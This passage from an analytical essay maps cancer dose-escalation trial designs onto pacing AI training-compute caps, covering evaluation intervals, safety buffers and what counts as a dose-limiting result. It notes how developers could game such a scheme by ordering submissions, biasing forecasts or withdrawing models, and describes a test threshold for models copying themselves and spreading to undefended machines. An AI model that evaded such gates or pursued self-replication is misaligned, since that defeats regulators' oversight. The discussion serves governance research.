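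Like the 3+3 design, BOIN uses only the results at the current dose. Its boundaries can also allow treatment to continue at a fairly toxic dose. Liao and colleagues describe an antibody trial with an accepted DLT rate of 33 percent, in which one of five patients had a DLT at the fifth level and two of six did at the sixth. The 3+3 design would make the fifth level the MTD, while BOIN would continue treatment at the sixth. A model fitted to all the results estimated a DLT rate of 36 percent at the sixth level, slightly over the limit, and 85 percent at the seventh. It recommended a new dose between the fifth and the sixth. Unlike a table of fixed levels, a model can recommend a dose that wasn't on the original list.

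Investigators can make the CRM nearly as transparent as an interval design. Wheeler and colleagues recommend working out, for the next few cohorts, which dose the model would assign after every possible combination of results. The investigators can then look for unwanted behaviour, such as continuing after several DLTs at a low dose, and adjust the design before anyone takes the drug.

### Real trials

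For years, few trials used the method. Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews in which model-based designs of all kinds made up 1.6 percent of phase I trials published from 1991 to 2006, and 5.4 percent of those from 2008 to 2014. Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014) collected 53 cancer trials that used the CRM or a close relative between 2003 and 2013 in *Adaptive dose-finding studies*. On average, the trials tested five dose levels in 25 to 35 patients, of whom 18 percent had a DLT. The DLT rate at doses above the MTD was 36 percent. About 39 percent of patients received the MTD, and 74 percent received the MTD or a dose one level away.

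Iasonos and O'Quigley, one of whom helped invent the method, conclude that it is safe in practice, and the average DLT rate of 18 percent supports this. The 74 percent of patients treated at the MTD or a neighbouring level is weaker evidence, because those levels usually make up three of the five in a five-level trial, and an even spread of patients would put 60 percent there. The 39 percent treated at the MTD itself is better evidence, since an even spread would put 20 percent there. Neither figure is compared with results from matched 3+3 trials.

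The six CRM trials in the survey of 84 targeted drugs allow a rough comparison with the 3+3 trials. They exposed fewer patients to doses above the MTD and tested more dose levels, with a median of ten against six. The MTD averaged 30 times the starting dose in the CRM trials and nine times in the 3+3 trials. But Le Tourneau and colleagues found that similar numbers of patients received doses below the MTD under all the designs. The CRM's efficiency seems to have let trials escalate further from the starting dose, without reducing the number of patients who got a dose that was probably too low.

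Wheeler and colleagues describe two trials in which the doctors overruled or adjusted the model. The first tested a leukaemia drug at five levels from 0.5 to 6 milligrams. The investigators based their skeleton on Chinese experience with a natural form of the same molecule. After three patients had no DLTs at the lowest dose, the model's recommended dose was the highest, a twelvefold increase, but the investigators chose 3 milligrams. They treated 12 of their 18 patients at 5 milligrams, where four had DLTs, and named that dose the MTD for a target DLT rate of 33 percent. Six patients received a dose below that level, compared with the nine who would have under the 3+3 design.

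The second trial tested rViscumin, a plant-derived protein, in patients with solid tumours. It used a version of the CRM without a prior, which can't estimate anything until at least one patient has had a DLT and one hasn't. Investigators therefore treated one patient per level until the 11th patient had the first DLT, and only then fitted the model. Patient 26 also had a DLT. The review committee then decided that the 11th patient's reaction should not have counted as a DLT, because it had cleared up the same day. Without that DLT, the estimates fell, and the next patient received a higher dose than patient 26 had. Coherence rules are meant to prevent such an increase straight after a DLT.

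The committee may well have been right. Only three of the 37 patients had a DLT on the final count, and a 3+3 trial would have needed at least 36 patients just to get through the lower levels. A model also makes it easy to correct an old mistake, because the statistician changes one entry and reruns the calculation. But a committee can also loosen the limit by revising earlier entries, and it will be most tempted to do so just after a bad result.

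### Simulations

Because nobody knows the true MTD in a real trial, most comparisons with the 3+3 design come from simulations. Iasonos and colleagues simulated eight sets of true DLT rates with a target of 25 percent. With five doses and 20 patients, the CRM found the correct dose in 57 to 67 percent of trials, and the 3+3 design in 26 to 39 percent. In all of these five-dose cases the correct dose was the highest one, which put the 3+3 design at a disadvantage because it tends to stop early. When the correct dose was the second of eight, the CRM found it in 48 percent of trials and the 3+3 design in 41 percent. The gap was smaller because the CRM often escalated past the correct dose and had to return to it. The 3+3 design also caused fewer DLTs.

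James and colleagues looked more closely at whether the designs chose doses that were too high or too low. They simulated eight dose-toxicity curves, four of them from real trials, and ran the CRM with six skeletons. Averaged over all the curves, the 3+3 design chose the correct dose in 50 percent of trials, a dose that was too low in 37 percent and one that was too high in 5 percent. The CRM chose the correct dose in 54 to 64 percent, depending on the skeleton, but chose too high a dose in 14 to 31 percent. Some of this difference arises because James and colleagues counted the highest dose with a DLT rate of up to 33 percent as correct, and the 3+3 design in effect aims for a lower rate. Even so, someone who cares much more about overshooting than undershooting might prefer the 3+3 design based on these results.

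The advantage may also disappear when there are few doses. Samantha Hinsley (2019), in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 design found the correct dose 45.7 percent of the time. The CRM averaged between 36.1 and 49.3 percent, depending on the prior and the cohort size, and she found no benefit from using it. In individual scenarios its success rate ranged from under 10 percent to over 90, depending on how close the prior guesses were to the truth. With one more dose, the result can look quite different. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on a kidney disease, reports four-dose simulations in which the CRM beat the 3+3 design in every scenario, once by 62 to 35 percent.

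Researchers also disagree about which design works better when doctors mistake a symptom of the disease for a side effect. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* cites evidence that model-based designs do, contrary to the usual argument for the 3+3 design. The answer probably depends on when the mistake happens and whether anyone corrects it.

### Sensitivity to guesses and to luck

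The choice of skeleton can matter more than the choice between the CRM and the 3+3 design. On one of the curves that James and colleagues took from a real trial, the CRM found the right dose 72 percent of the time with the best skeleton and 35 percent with the worst. The 3+3 design found it 65 percent of the time, more often than the CRM did with four of the six skeletons. A skeleton that matched the true curve exactly didn't always do best. James and colleagues also found that most published trials neither reported their skeleton nor explained where it came from, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the investigators chose it well.

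Oron and Hoff criticise the method on different grounds. They compared it with a simple up-and-down design, in which investigators treat two patients at a time, raise the dose if neither has a DLT, and lower it otherwise. In simulations with 32 patients and six doses, the two designs found the MTD about equally often, but the CRM was much less consistent from one trial to the next. In a scenario that suited the CRM, an average of about 8.5 of 15 cohorts received the correct dose, but in 14 percent of trials no more than two did. In another scenario, the trial began at the correct dose, and in a fifth of the simulated trials the CRM moved away from that dose immediately and never returned to it.

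In one set of simulations, researchers kept the same simulated patients and changed only the order in which the patients entered the trial. The results varied almost as much as when the patients themselves differed. A few sensitive patients at the start can lower the model's estimate of the tolerable dose. The model then keeps selecting low doses, which produce little evidence that might correct the error. By the eighth cohort, about half of the simulated trials had given the same dose five times in a row, and those trials were no more likely than the others to have settled on the right dose. Many statisticians had taken early settling as a sign that the method was working.

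These results don't refute the case for the CRM, because a design can be erratic in single trials and still be right more often on average. But a drug normally gets only one phase I trial, and its investigators can't tell whether theirs was lucky. In one scenario, changing only the prior moved the success rate from 41 to 7 percent. The lower rate came from a prior that strongly favoured low doses when the correct dose was the highest, so the error in this case was at least a cautious one.

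### Forecasts as a skeleton for compute

This version of the CRM for training compute is conjecture, like the 3+3 version before it. Developers and independent forecasters would study models smaller than the first cap and estimate, for each planned cap, the chance that a model trained at that size produces a blocking result. The regulator would publish these estimates as the skeleton, along with a prior, a target rate and an overdose limit. After testing the models trained at each cap, the regulator would update the estimates for all larger caps, and it could raise the cap only to a size that stayed within the overdose limit.

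Such a scheme would suit compute in some ways. Very few developers can train a model at the largest permitted size, so a method that combines evidence from every level is more useful than one that starts over at each level. Compute is also continuous, so the regulator could set an intermediate cap if the statistical model's estimates supported one. Forecasters would also have to commit to numbers that later results could prove wrong.

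Clean results carry little information when bad ones are rare. Suppose that the skeleton for five caps is 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, with the same three values of b and the same prior as in the drug example. Before any tests, the estimated chance of a blocking result at the second cap is 3.0 percent. It falls to 2.7 percent if three models pass every test at the first cap, and rises to 8.7 percent if one of the three produces a blocking result. The scheme would rightly react strongly to a failure, but as long as nothing went wrong, its estimates would depend almost entirely on the original forecasts. This situation may be common, since Li and colleagues found that 48 percent of recent dose-escalation trials never reached an MTD.

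With a single parameter, results at low doses also change the estimates for higher ones. In the drug example, six patients without a DLT at doses 2 and 3 lower the estimate for dose 5 from 54 to 42 percent, although nobody has taken dose 4 or dose 5. If a dangerous ability appeared only above a certain model size, a run of clean results below that size would make the regulator more confident about exceeding it. The skeleton is therefore only as reliable as researchers' forecasts of capabilities across a step in compute, and their ability to make such forecasts is far from established.

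A regulator would also have to change the method's aim. The CRM is designed to treat as many patients as possible at the target DLT rate, because a patient with advanced cancer is worse off with too little of the drug. If a regulator applied that aim unchanged to compute, the industry would stay at the training-run size where the accepted share of models was dangerous. The overdose limit would have to become the main rule and be much lower than 25 percent. With a 1 percent limit in the drug example, if doses with a DLT rate above the target count as too toxic, 16 patients in a row would have to take dose 1 without a DLT before anyone could receive dose 2. Sixteen training runs at the largest permitted size would take the industry a long time.

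The method's sensitivity to guesses and to order would be a bigger problem for compute than for drugs, because developers could exploit it. A developer can choose which of its models to submit first, whereas patients join a trial in whatever order they fall ill. A developer that helped to write the skeleton would also have reason to make it optimistic. In the simulations by James and colleagues, the "aggressive" skeleton led to too high a dose in 29 percent of trials, twice as often as the "conservative" one. The regulator could limit this by testing all the models at a given cap before updating, and by running the calculation with several skeletons from different forecasters and following the most cautious result. It could also refuse to reclassify an old blocking result in the same meeting that decides on an increase.

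## How large each step should be

Investigators choose the dose levels before the trial starts, because neither the 3+3 design nor the continual reassessment method specifies how far apart they should be. The spacing limits how much harm one wrong decision can do. A mistake will probably make someone ill if the next dose is a third higher than the last safe one, but it could kill them if the dose is ten times higher. A regulator raising a compute cap would also have to choose the size of each step, but with much less evidence.

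### The starting dose

*Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) describes how investigators usually set the first dose at the time. They gave the first patients a tenth of the dose that killed 10 percent of the animals in the most sensitive species tested, in case people tolerated less of the drug than animals did.

The first dose was therefore nearly always low, but how low varied greatly. Simon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 real trials of nine drugs. Their estimates imply that the dose at which an average patient had an even chance of at least moderate side effects was anywhere from 3 to 500 times the starting dose. Five of the trials tested the same drug, flavone acetic acid, and even among those the multiple ranged from about 4 to 500. These are rough estimates from small trials, but investigators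 clearly had little idea how far they would have to raise the dose.

An AI regulator can't test on animals, and the closest substitute, smaller models, provides a different kind of evidence. Toxicologists find a dose that kills animals and set the first human dose well below it. A regulator would know of training runs that had not led to a catastrophe, but not of a size that had, so it would have no harmful size to divide by ten. The natural first cap is about the size of the largest models that people have already tested and used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A regulator might still prefer to start lower, for instance because it distrusted the tests on existing models, but the drug rule doesn't support any particular number.

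### Steps that shrink

Investigators traditionally set the doses after the first one using a *modified Fibonacci* series, which raises the dose by 100 percent, then by 67, 50 and 40 percent, and by 33 percent at every step after that. The first six steps raise the dose to 2, 3.3, 5, 7, 9.3 and 12.4 times the starting dose. The series has little in common with the real Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it and the increases settle at about 62 percent.

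Large steps make sense far below the toxic range, where patients lose more from a useless dose than from a slightly excessive one. Near the toxic range the opposite is true, so smaller steps make sense. But the series reduces step size according to the number of steps taken, regardless of how patients respond. If the toxic range begins at 500 times the starting dose, the steps fall to 33 percent while the dose is still about 70 times too low. Investigators would need 19 increases to reach the toxic range and would treat at least 57 patients before reaching it, most of them with almost no chance of benefit.

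One remedy that Simon and colleagues discuss is to measure how much of the drug reached the blood of mice at the dose that killed a tenth of them, then escalate quickly until patients approach the same exposure. This works only if a sensitive test for the drug exists and people respond to a given exposure much as mice do. Simon and colleagues' own remedy, *accelerated titration*, requires neither condition. Investigators take large steps until the first signs of toxicity, and small ones after that.

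### What accelerated titration gains and costs

Simon and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials from each of their 20 fitted models under four designs. Design 1 was the 3+3 rule with steps of 40 percent. In the other three, the accelerated designs, investigators treated one patient per level until one had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) or two had moderate side effects, then switched to design 1. A patient who tolerated one course well received a higher dose in the next. Design 2 kept the 40 percent steps throughout, while designs 3 and 4 roughly doubled the dose at each early step. Design 4 also counted side effects from later courses of treatment, so it could slow down sooner.

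| Average per trial | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Mild side effects at worst | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Dose-limiting (grade 3) at worst | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Unacceptable (grade 4) at worst | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of patients with grade 3 or 4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |

All four designs were about equally good at finding the maximum tolerated dose. Compared with design 1, design 4 gave about 18 fewer patients per trial a dose that was probably too low to help, but caused severe toxicity in about two more. Simon and colleagues consider that a good trade-off, and for patients with advanced cancer it probably is. But each patient's risk of severe toxicity rises from 18 to 45 percent, because design 4 treats half as many patients and causes a similar number of severe toxicities. Someone deciding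 whether to enrol would care more about their own risk than about the total number of severe toxicities.

In the simulations, design 2 needed far fewer patients than design 1 but slightly more cohorts, so it would save little time in a trial where patients were easy to find. Only doubling the dose cut the number of cohorts substantially. Each compute level takes months of training and testing, however many models developers train at it, so most of the time saved would likewise have to come from larger steps.

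Doubling the dose is fairly safe if moderate side effects appear at much lower doses than severe ones. *Accelerated titration designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example in which the two are about four 40 percent steps apart, or nearly a fourfold difference in dose. For many drugs, the gap is smaller. In seven of the 20 trials, the fitted gap was less than a doubling, so an average patient could go from mild side effects to a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) in one early step. Designs 2 and 4 caused the most additional harm in three of these seven trials, with more than three extra patients per trial having grade 4 toxicity. In all three, the gap was less than a single 40 percent step.

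### The intervals AI companies chose

AI companies faced a similar problem in deciding how often to test their models for dangerous abilities. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to run such tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It planned to estimate effective compute from how a model's abilities scaled, for example from its errors in predicting unseen text. Testing partway through a run resembles raising the dose within one patient, since the same model passes through several levels of compute.

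*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, quotes two other early policies. Google DeepMind was aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI said it would test as often as needed, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough.

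| Schedule | Step ratio | Total increase after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Fibonacci | 2, falling to 1.33 | 12 |
| OpenAI (as of 2024) | 2 | 64 |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4 | 4,096 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6 | 46,656 |

The company figures are intervals between tests, which restrict training less than a maximum step size would. Investigators in a trial wait for the results from one dose before they give the next, whereas Anthropic's policy allowed training to continue during the tests.

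These ratios don't show that the companies were hundreds of times as reckless as oncologists, because the risk of a step also depends on how steeply harm rises with dose or compute. For some of the drugs that Simon and colleagues studied, a dose increase of 20 percent separated moderate side effects from dose-limiting ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year, a rate of increase in dose that no patient could survive for a decade.

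The ratio also depends on the unit. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Six such steps multiply effective compute by 46,656 but model size by only 64 to 244.

A fairer way to compare step sizes is to count how many steps fit between the first warning and serious harm. In Dancey and colleagues' example, there is room for four increases of 40 percent, or two doublings. Anthropic intended its tests to give warning at one sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous, which leaves room for about 1.3 fourfold steps. A trial that doubles the dose at each step has the same margin if the drug's severe side effects begin at about two and a half times the dose that causes moderate ones. By this measure, Anthropic's schedule was no more reckless than many accelerated drug trials, as long as the factor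 of six was right. However, that factor was a design target, whereas the drug figures come from patients.

### The safety buffer

The *safety buffer* is the distance, in effective compute, between the level at which tests give warning and the level at which a model is dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at level T, the tests give warning at T/6, and the company runs them after every fourfold increase. A model just below T/6 can pass, but the next model tested will still be below 4T/6, or about 0.67T. So the first model to trigger the tests is below the dangerous level, and the company can stop there.

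The model may improve after that, however. Suppose that someone later finds a better way to fine-tune it or to connect it to software tools, and that this is worth as much as a twofold increase in compute. The model then performs like one at 1.33T, although nobody has trained a larger one. In general, if the buffer is B, the step ratio is r and the later gain is g, the worst case stays below T only if r × g is no larger than B. With a sixfold buffer, the three companies' intervals give:

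| Step ratio | Highest level of first model to trigger | After a twofold gain | Largest later gain the buffer can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33T | 0.67T | 3-fold |
| 4 | 0.67T | 1.33T | 1.5-fold |
| 6 | T | 2T | None |

These are worst cases. If the first model to trigger the tests is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval on a logarithmic scale, a twofold gain would push it past T about one time in five under the fourfold schedule. But the remaining factor of 1.5 also has to cover any training that continues while the tests run.

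A twofold gain is small compared with the 5- to 20-fold gain from later improvements that Heim and Koessler cite. Good testers try to bring out everything a model can do (elicitation), so their results should already include part of that gain. If the results included none of it, a company using fourfold steps would need a 20- to 80-fold buffer. At the upper end, the tests would have to detect danger in a model trained with little more than 1 percent of the dangerous amount of compute, and such a model might show no sign of the dangerous ability.

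The calculation also assumes that the tests trigger at T/6, which requires a company to know roughly where T is. If a test meant to trigger at T/6 actually triggers at T/3, the first model to trigger it could already be at 1.33T, even before anyone improves it.

To its credit, Anthropic acknowledged in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that it had not solved this problem (Anthropic, 2026). It had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, the best-known safety margin in the field. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates and never measured the buffer. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

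The second version of the policy, issued the same month, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month limit to six months, because teams working to the shorter deadline had tested often at the expense of testing well. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, sets the interval by time instead of compute, with a Risk Report due every three to six months. Anthropic adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

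A calendar is easier to follow than a compute interval, but the steps get larger when progress speeds up. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold if AI doubles the rate of progress. Six months between tests would cover a threefold increase at the normal rate and a ninefold increase when AI was accelerating its own development. The additional analyses should help, though they depend on the company's own judgement of what counts as significant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and a sudden change could make a buffer of any size inadequate.

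### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed cap on training compute does not limit effective compute, so it allows more capable models as methods improve, just as a fixed dose would have a greater effect if the drug became stronger between cohorts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the improvement in methods as a *compute efficiency gain*, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

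Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report* gives twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability directly and gets a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable.

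The highest overall figure, about 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how quickly developers match an existing model's abilities using less compute. A commenter on that essay objects that the result comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. The objection seems fair, because the first model to reach some level of ability may have used compute inefficiently, which would make it easy to match with less compute. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) nonetheless keeps the whole range of 3 to 60.

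Even the low end of that range would make each step of a cap much larger in effective compute. Suppose a regulator raises the cap fourfold once a year while methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows twelvefold with each step, and about three-million-fold over six steps. To hold the effective step to fourfold, the regulator could raise the raw cap by only a third, the smallest step in the modified Fibonacci series. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the regulator would have to cut the raw cap by 60 percent each year. *The Closing Window* warns that lowering thresholds can't work forever. If anyone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

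The cap might itself slow these gains. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes may account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023. Developers switched from an older kind of network to the transformer, and later found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so part of what looks like steady yearly progress may come from growing compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes such methods from those that reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

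This would help a regulator while the cap stayed fixed but cause a problem when it rose. For instance, if a method tripled efficiency at the present cap and quadrupled it at a cap four times as large, raising the cap to that level would increase effective compute by a factor of 16/3, or about 5.3, rather than 4. A regulator that had measured the method's benefit only at the present cap would underestimate the step.

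Compute at the time of use adds to the problem, because a developer can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that such methods improve a model's abilities after training. The training record would still show the original number of operations, although the model could now do more than it could when the regulator tested it, as if a drug dose became stronger after the patient had swallowed it. The regulator could test each model with as much compute as a determined user might use, and test it again when more people could afford that amount, since waiting for the next rise in the training cap would be too late.

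### When steps are too small

Small steps also have drawbacks, even though all of this seems to favour them. Simon and colleagues chose 40 percent steps partly because patients vary so much that investigators usually can't estimate the right dose more precisely than that. With smaller steps, they would treat more patients without being able to tell neighbouring levels apart. The same presumably applies to compute. If two caps are so close that test results differ more between models at the same cap than between the caps, the regulator learns little from stopping at both.

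The larger drawback of small steps is the time they take. Raising a cap a hundredfold takes four steps if each quadruples it, seven if each doubles it, and 17 if each raises it by a third. At one step a year, as the calendar in *Rolling Thresholds* would suggest, increases of a third would take 17 years, and people would have to wait for any benefits the larger models could bring.

A third drawback of raising the cap slowly is that training compute could jump further if the policy failed, a problem that Forethought raised for Plan A. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses *overhang* to mean how far leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. If unrestricted training runs would have grown fivefold a year, a cap that rose by a third each year would hold them to 1/53 of their unrestricted size after three years. If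 the cap then ended, developers could take the equivalent of almost three fourfold steps at once, with no tests in between. If the cap had risen fourfold a year, the gap would be only about twofold.

AI Impacts argues that such a jump would happen only if the policy ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and if they could then catch up with where they would have been. They probably couldn't catch up completely, because a cap would also limit what they learn from each large training run and the revenue that helps pay for the next generation of models. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how close they would get, and nobody else seems to know either. The 53-fold figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, the possibility of a jump is a good reason to prefer a gradually rising ceiling, as AI Impacts recommends, to one that stays fixed and then expires. It is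 also a reason not to make the steps so small that developers and governments lose patience with the scheme.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that small steps would do the most good once AI systems are more capable, because the risks are higher then and the systems can help with safety research. It criticises rules that hold constant the share of compute spent on AI research, because most of the time they gain comes while systems are still relatively weak. One of its alternatives would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training about nine months earlier. The project's modelling suggests that this would allow faster progress than fixed shares at low levels of ability and slower progress at high ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly said that more dangerous levels might call for tests after every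 doubling. In November 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed writing such pacing into law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a pause but calls for speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Accelerated titration follows the same pattern. A regulator could copy it by raising the cap fourfold at a time until some model produced a warning short of a blocking result, and twofold after that. The regulator would have to measure the steps in effective compute, which limits how long each one can last. If methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute doubles in about seven and a half months even if the cap on raw compute is frozen. The regulator would have to finish testing within that time or lower the raw cap while it tested.

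## What counts as a dose-limiting toxicity

Every escalation rule uses a count of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), so its strictness depends on which events the protocol defines as DLTs. Two trials of the same drug in identical patients could stop at different doses because one used a narrower definition. A regulator listing the results that would block a larger AI training run would face the same problem. The regulator would also face a larger one, because the worst harms are unacceptable even once and the rule therefore can't wait for them to occur.

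### Severity, cause and timing

A protocol defines a DLT by how severe a reaction is, whether the drug caused it and when it happens. Most cancer trials grade severity on a scale from the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) or an earlier version:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild symptoms or none, with no need for treatment |
| 2 | Moderate; may limit activities such as cooking or shopping |
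| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; may require hospital care or leave the patient unable to wash or dress |
| 4 | Life-threatening, with an urgent need for treatment |
| 5 | Death |

A DLT is usually a reaction of grade 3 or higher, according to *Modelling semi‐attributable toxicity in dual‐agent phase I trials with non‐concurrent drug administration*. That definition does not include grade 2 symptoms, even those that last for months, though they can make a patient's life miserable. *Health-related quality of life as an endpoint in oncology phase I trials* reports that researchers disagree about which toxicities and grades belong in the definition.

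The grade does not indicate the cause. The National Cancer Institute defines an adverse event as any unfavourable sign, symptom or disease that coincides with a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Investigators judge the cause separately, and typically count an event if the drug may have contributed. They also count only events within a set period, although *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* reports that seven of 17 DLTs occurred after it.

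Protocols then add exceptions. In *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer*, a reaction of grade 3 or higher counted only if it lasted more than 72 hours, and grade 3 anaemia didn't count at all. But reducing, skipping or delaying a dose because of toxicity counted as a DLT in itself. In *Quick efficacy seeking trial (QuEST1)*, which combined four drugs for prostate cancer, a severe reaction didn't count if doctors already knew that one of the drugs could cause it, because the investigators wanted to find out whether the combination did anything new. That is a reasonable aim, but it meant a patient could become seriously ill without adding to the count. Comparing DLT rates between trials is risky because their exceptions differ.

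### One case of diarrhoea

In *Phase I Dose-Escalation Trial of an Innovative Chemotherapy Regimen*, Bellio, Bertaut and colleagues (2021) describe a small trial in which a borderline case probably changed the result. They gave patients with advanced bowel cancer a combination of drugs and varied the dose of one, irinotecan, under the 3+3 design. The dose levels were 60, 70 and 90 milligrams per square metre of body surface, starting at 70. Grade 3 diarrhoea in the first two cycles counted as a DLT only if it persisted despite treatment.

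At 70 milligrams, one of six patients had a DLT, so the investigators raised the dose to 90. Two of the six patients at that dose had DLTs, and the investigators chose 70 for the next phase of testing.

A seventh patient, a 63-year-old woman, had also received the drug, and she must have been at the 70-milligram level, judging by the number treated at each dose. She developed grade 3 diarrhoea, which the investigators attributed to the treatment. It lasted less than three days with good care, so it wasn't a DLT. She then withdrew her consent before a second cycle, and the investigators left her out of the evaluation.

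If her diarrhoea had counted, two of six patients at 70 milligrams would have had DLTs. The trial would have moved down to 60 instead of up to 90, and 60 would have been the highest possible recommended dose. Nobody would have taken the 90-milligram dose, which gave two more patients severe diarrhoea.

The investigators followed their protocol, and a short bout of treatable diarrhoea may be a poor reason to withhold a drug from people with few options. Still, it is uncomfortable that a patient can have a severe side effect, leave the trial and not be counted as evidence against the dose. She would probably have counted under the mifepristone trial's rule about skipped doses. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for models that developers withdraw before testing is complete, because otherwise a developer could keep a bad result from counting by withdrawing the model.

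### Why cancer trials accept so much toxicity

A target DLT rate of 20 to 33 percent would be shockingly high for most products. The usual justification, given by O'Quigley and Zohar (2006) in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, is that a chemotherapy dose that causes no toxicity won't do much to the cancer either. Oncologists therefore treat toxicity as a sign that the dose is high enough to work. Patients for whom standard treatment has failed also have comparatively little to lose.

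O'Quigley and Zohar trace the exact percentages to older designs, in which investigators escalated until about one patient in three had a DLT, judged that dose too toxic, and chose the one below it, where the rate was closer to one in four or five. They admit that the choice of target is somewhat arbitrary. Wheeler and colleagues say it should depend on the disease, the alternatives, the patients' condition and the events that count as DLTs, and they mention trials with targets as high as 40 percent. The definition and the target have to be set together, because investigators who counted only life-threatening reactions as DLTs could hardly accept them in a third of their patients.

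Few patients in phase I cancer trials die of the treatment. The US National Cancer Institute sponsored 465 such trials for solid tumours from 2000 to 2019, with 13,847 patients. Treatment caused or may have caused the deaths of 0.7 percent of them, and about another 7 percent died of other causes during treatment. The share of deaths linked to treatment didn't change significantly, while the share of patients whose tumours responded rose from 9.6 percent in the early years to 18 percent in the last seven.

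In the trials that Iasonos and O'Quigley collected, 18 percent of patients had a DLT. Dividing that by the death rate gives roughly 25 DLTs for every death from treatment. The two rates come from different sets of trials, so the ratio is only approximate, but patients clearly survive nearly all the events that stop a trial.

### Harm that nobody can count

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is usually an instance of the harm the trial is meant to limit, mild enough that the patient survives and investigators can count it. Severe diarrhoea at one dose is direct evidence that a higher dose will cause more of it, and this inference doesn't require a theory linking diarrhoea to some other kind of event.

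An evaluation gate must count *precursors* as dose-limiting toxicities. These are abilities or events that make an AI catastrophe more likely without being one. In 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and no regulator could wait for two of those among six models before lowering the compute cap. The AI Futures Project argues that after-the-fact evaluation is useless when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable, so any assessment has to be made beforehand.

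This adds a step of reasoning that drug trials mostly avoid. Suppose a share r of the models at some size show the precursor, each of those models has a chance c of leading to a catastrophe, and the other models are safe. The risk per model is then r × c. A regulator willing to accept a risk of one in 10,000 could tolerate the precursor in one model out of 100 if c were 1 percent, but in only one out of 5,000 if c were 50 percent. Oncologists can estimate the equivalent of c from their records, and the ratio of 25 DLTs to one death gives a crude estimate. AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

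Some DLTs are precursors to harm too. A low white blood cell count may do a patient little harm unless it leads to an infection. Doctors know how often it does because they have seen it in many thousands of people. The precursors available for AI are dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour and incidents in use, but nobody knows how often any of them leads to serious harm.

### Dangerous capabilities

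The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy set an unusually explicit threshold for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a program that spreads to undefended machines, and wanted each task in the final set to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, but the rule is still a good example because anyone can work out what it implies.

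If a model succeeds on each try with probability q, and the tries are independent, it passes a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^10. With five equally hard tasks, it must pass three of them.

| Success rate on each try | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
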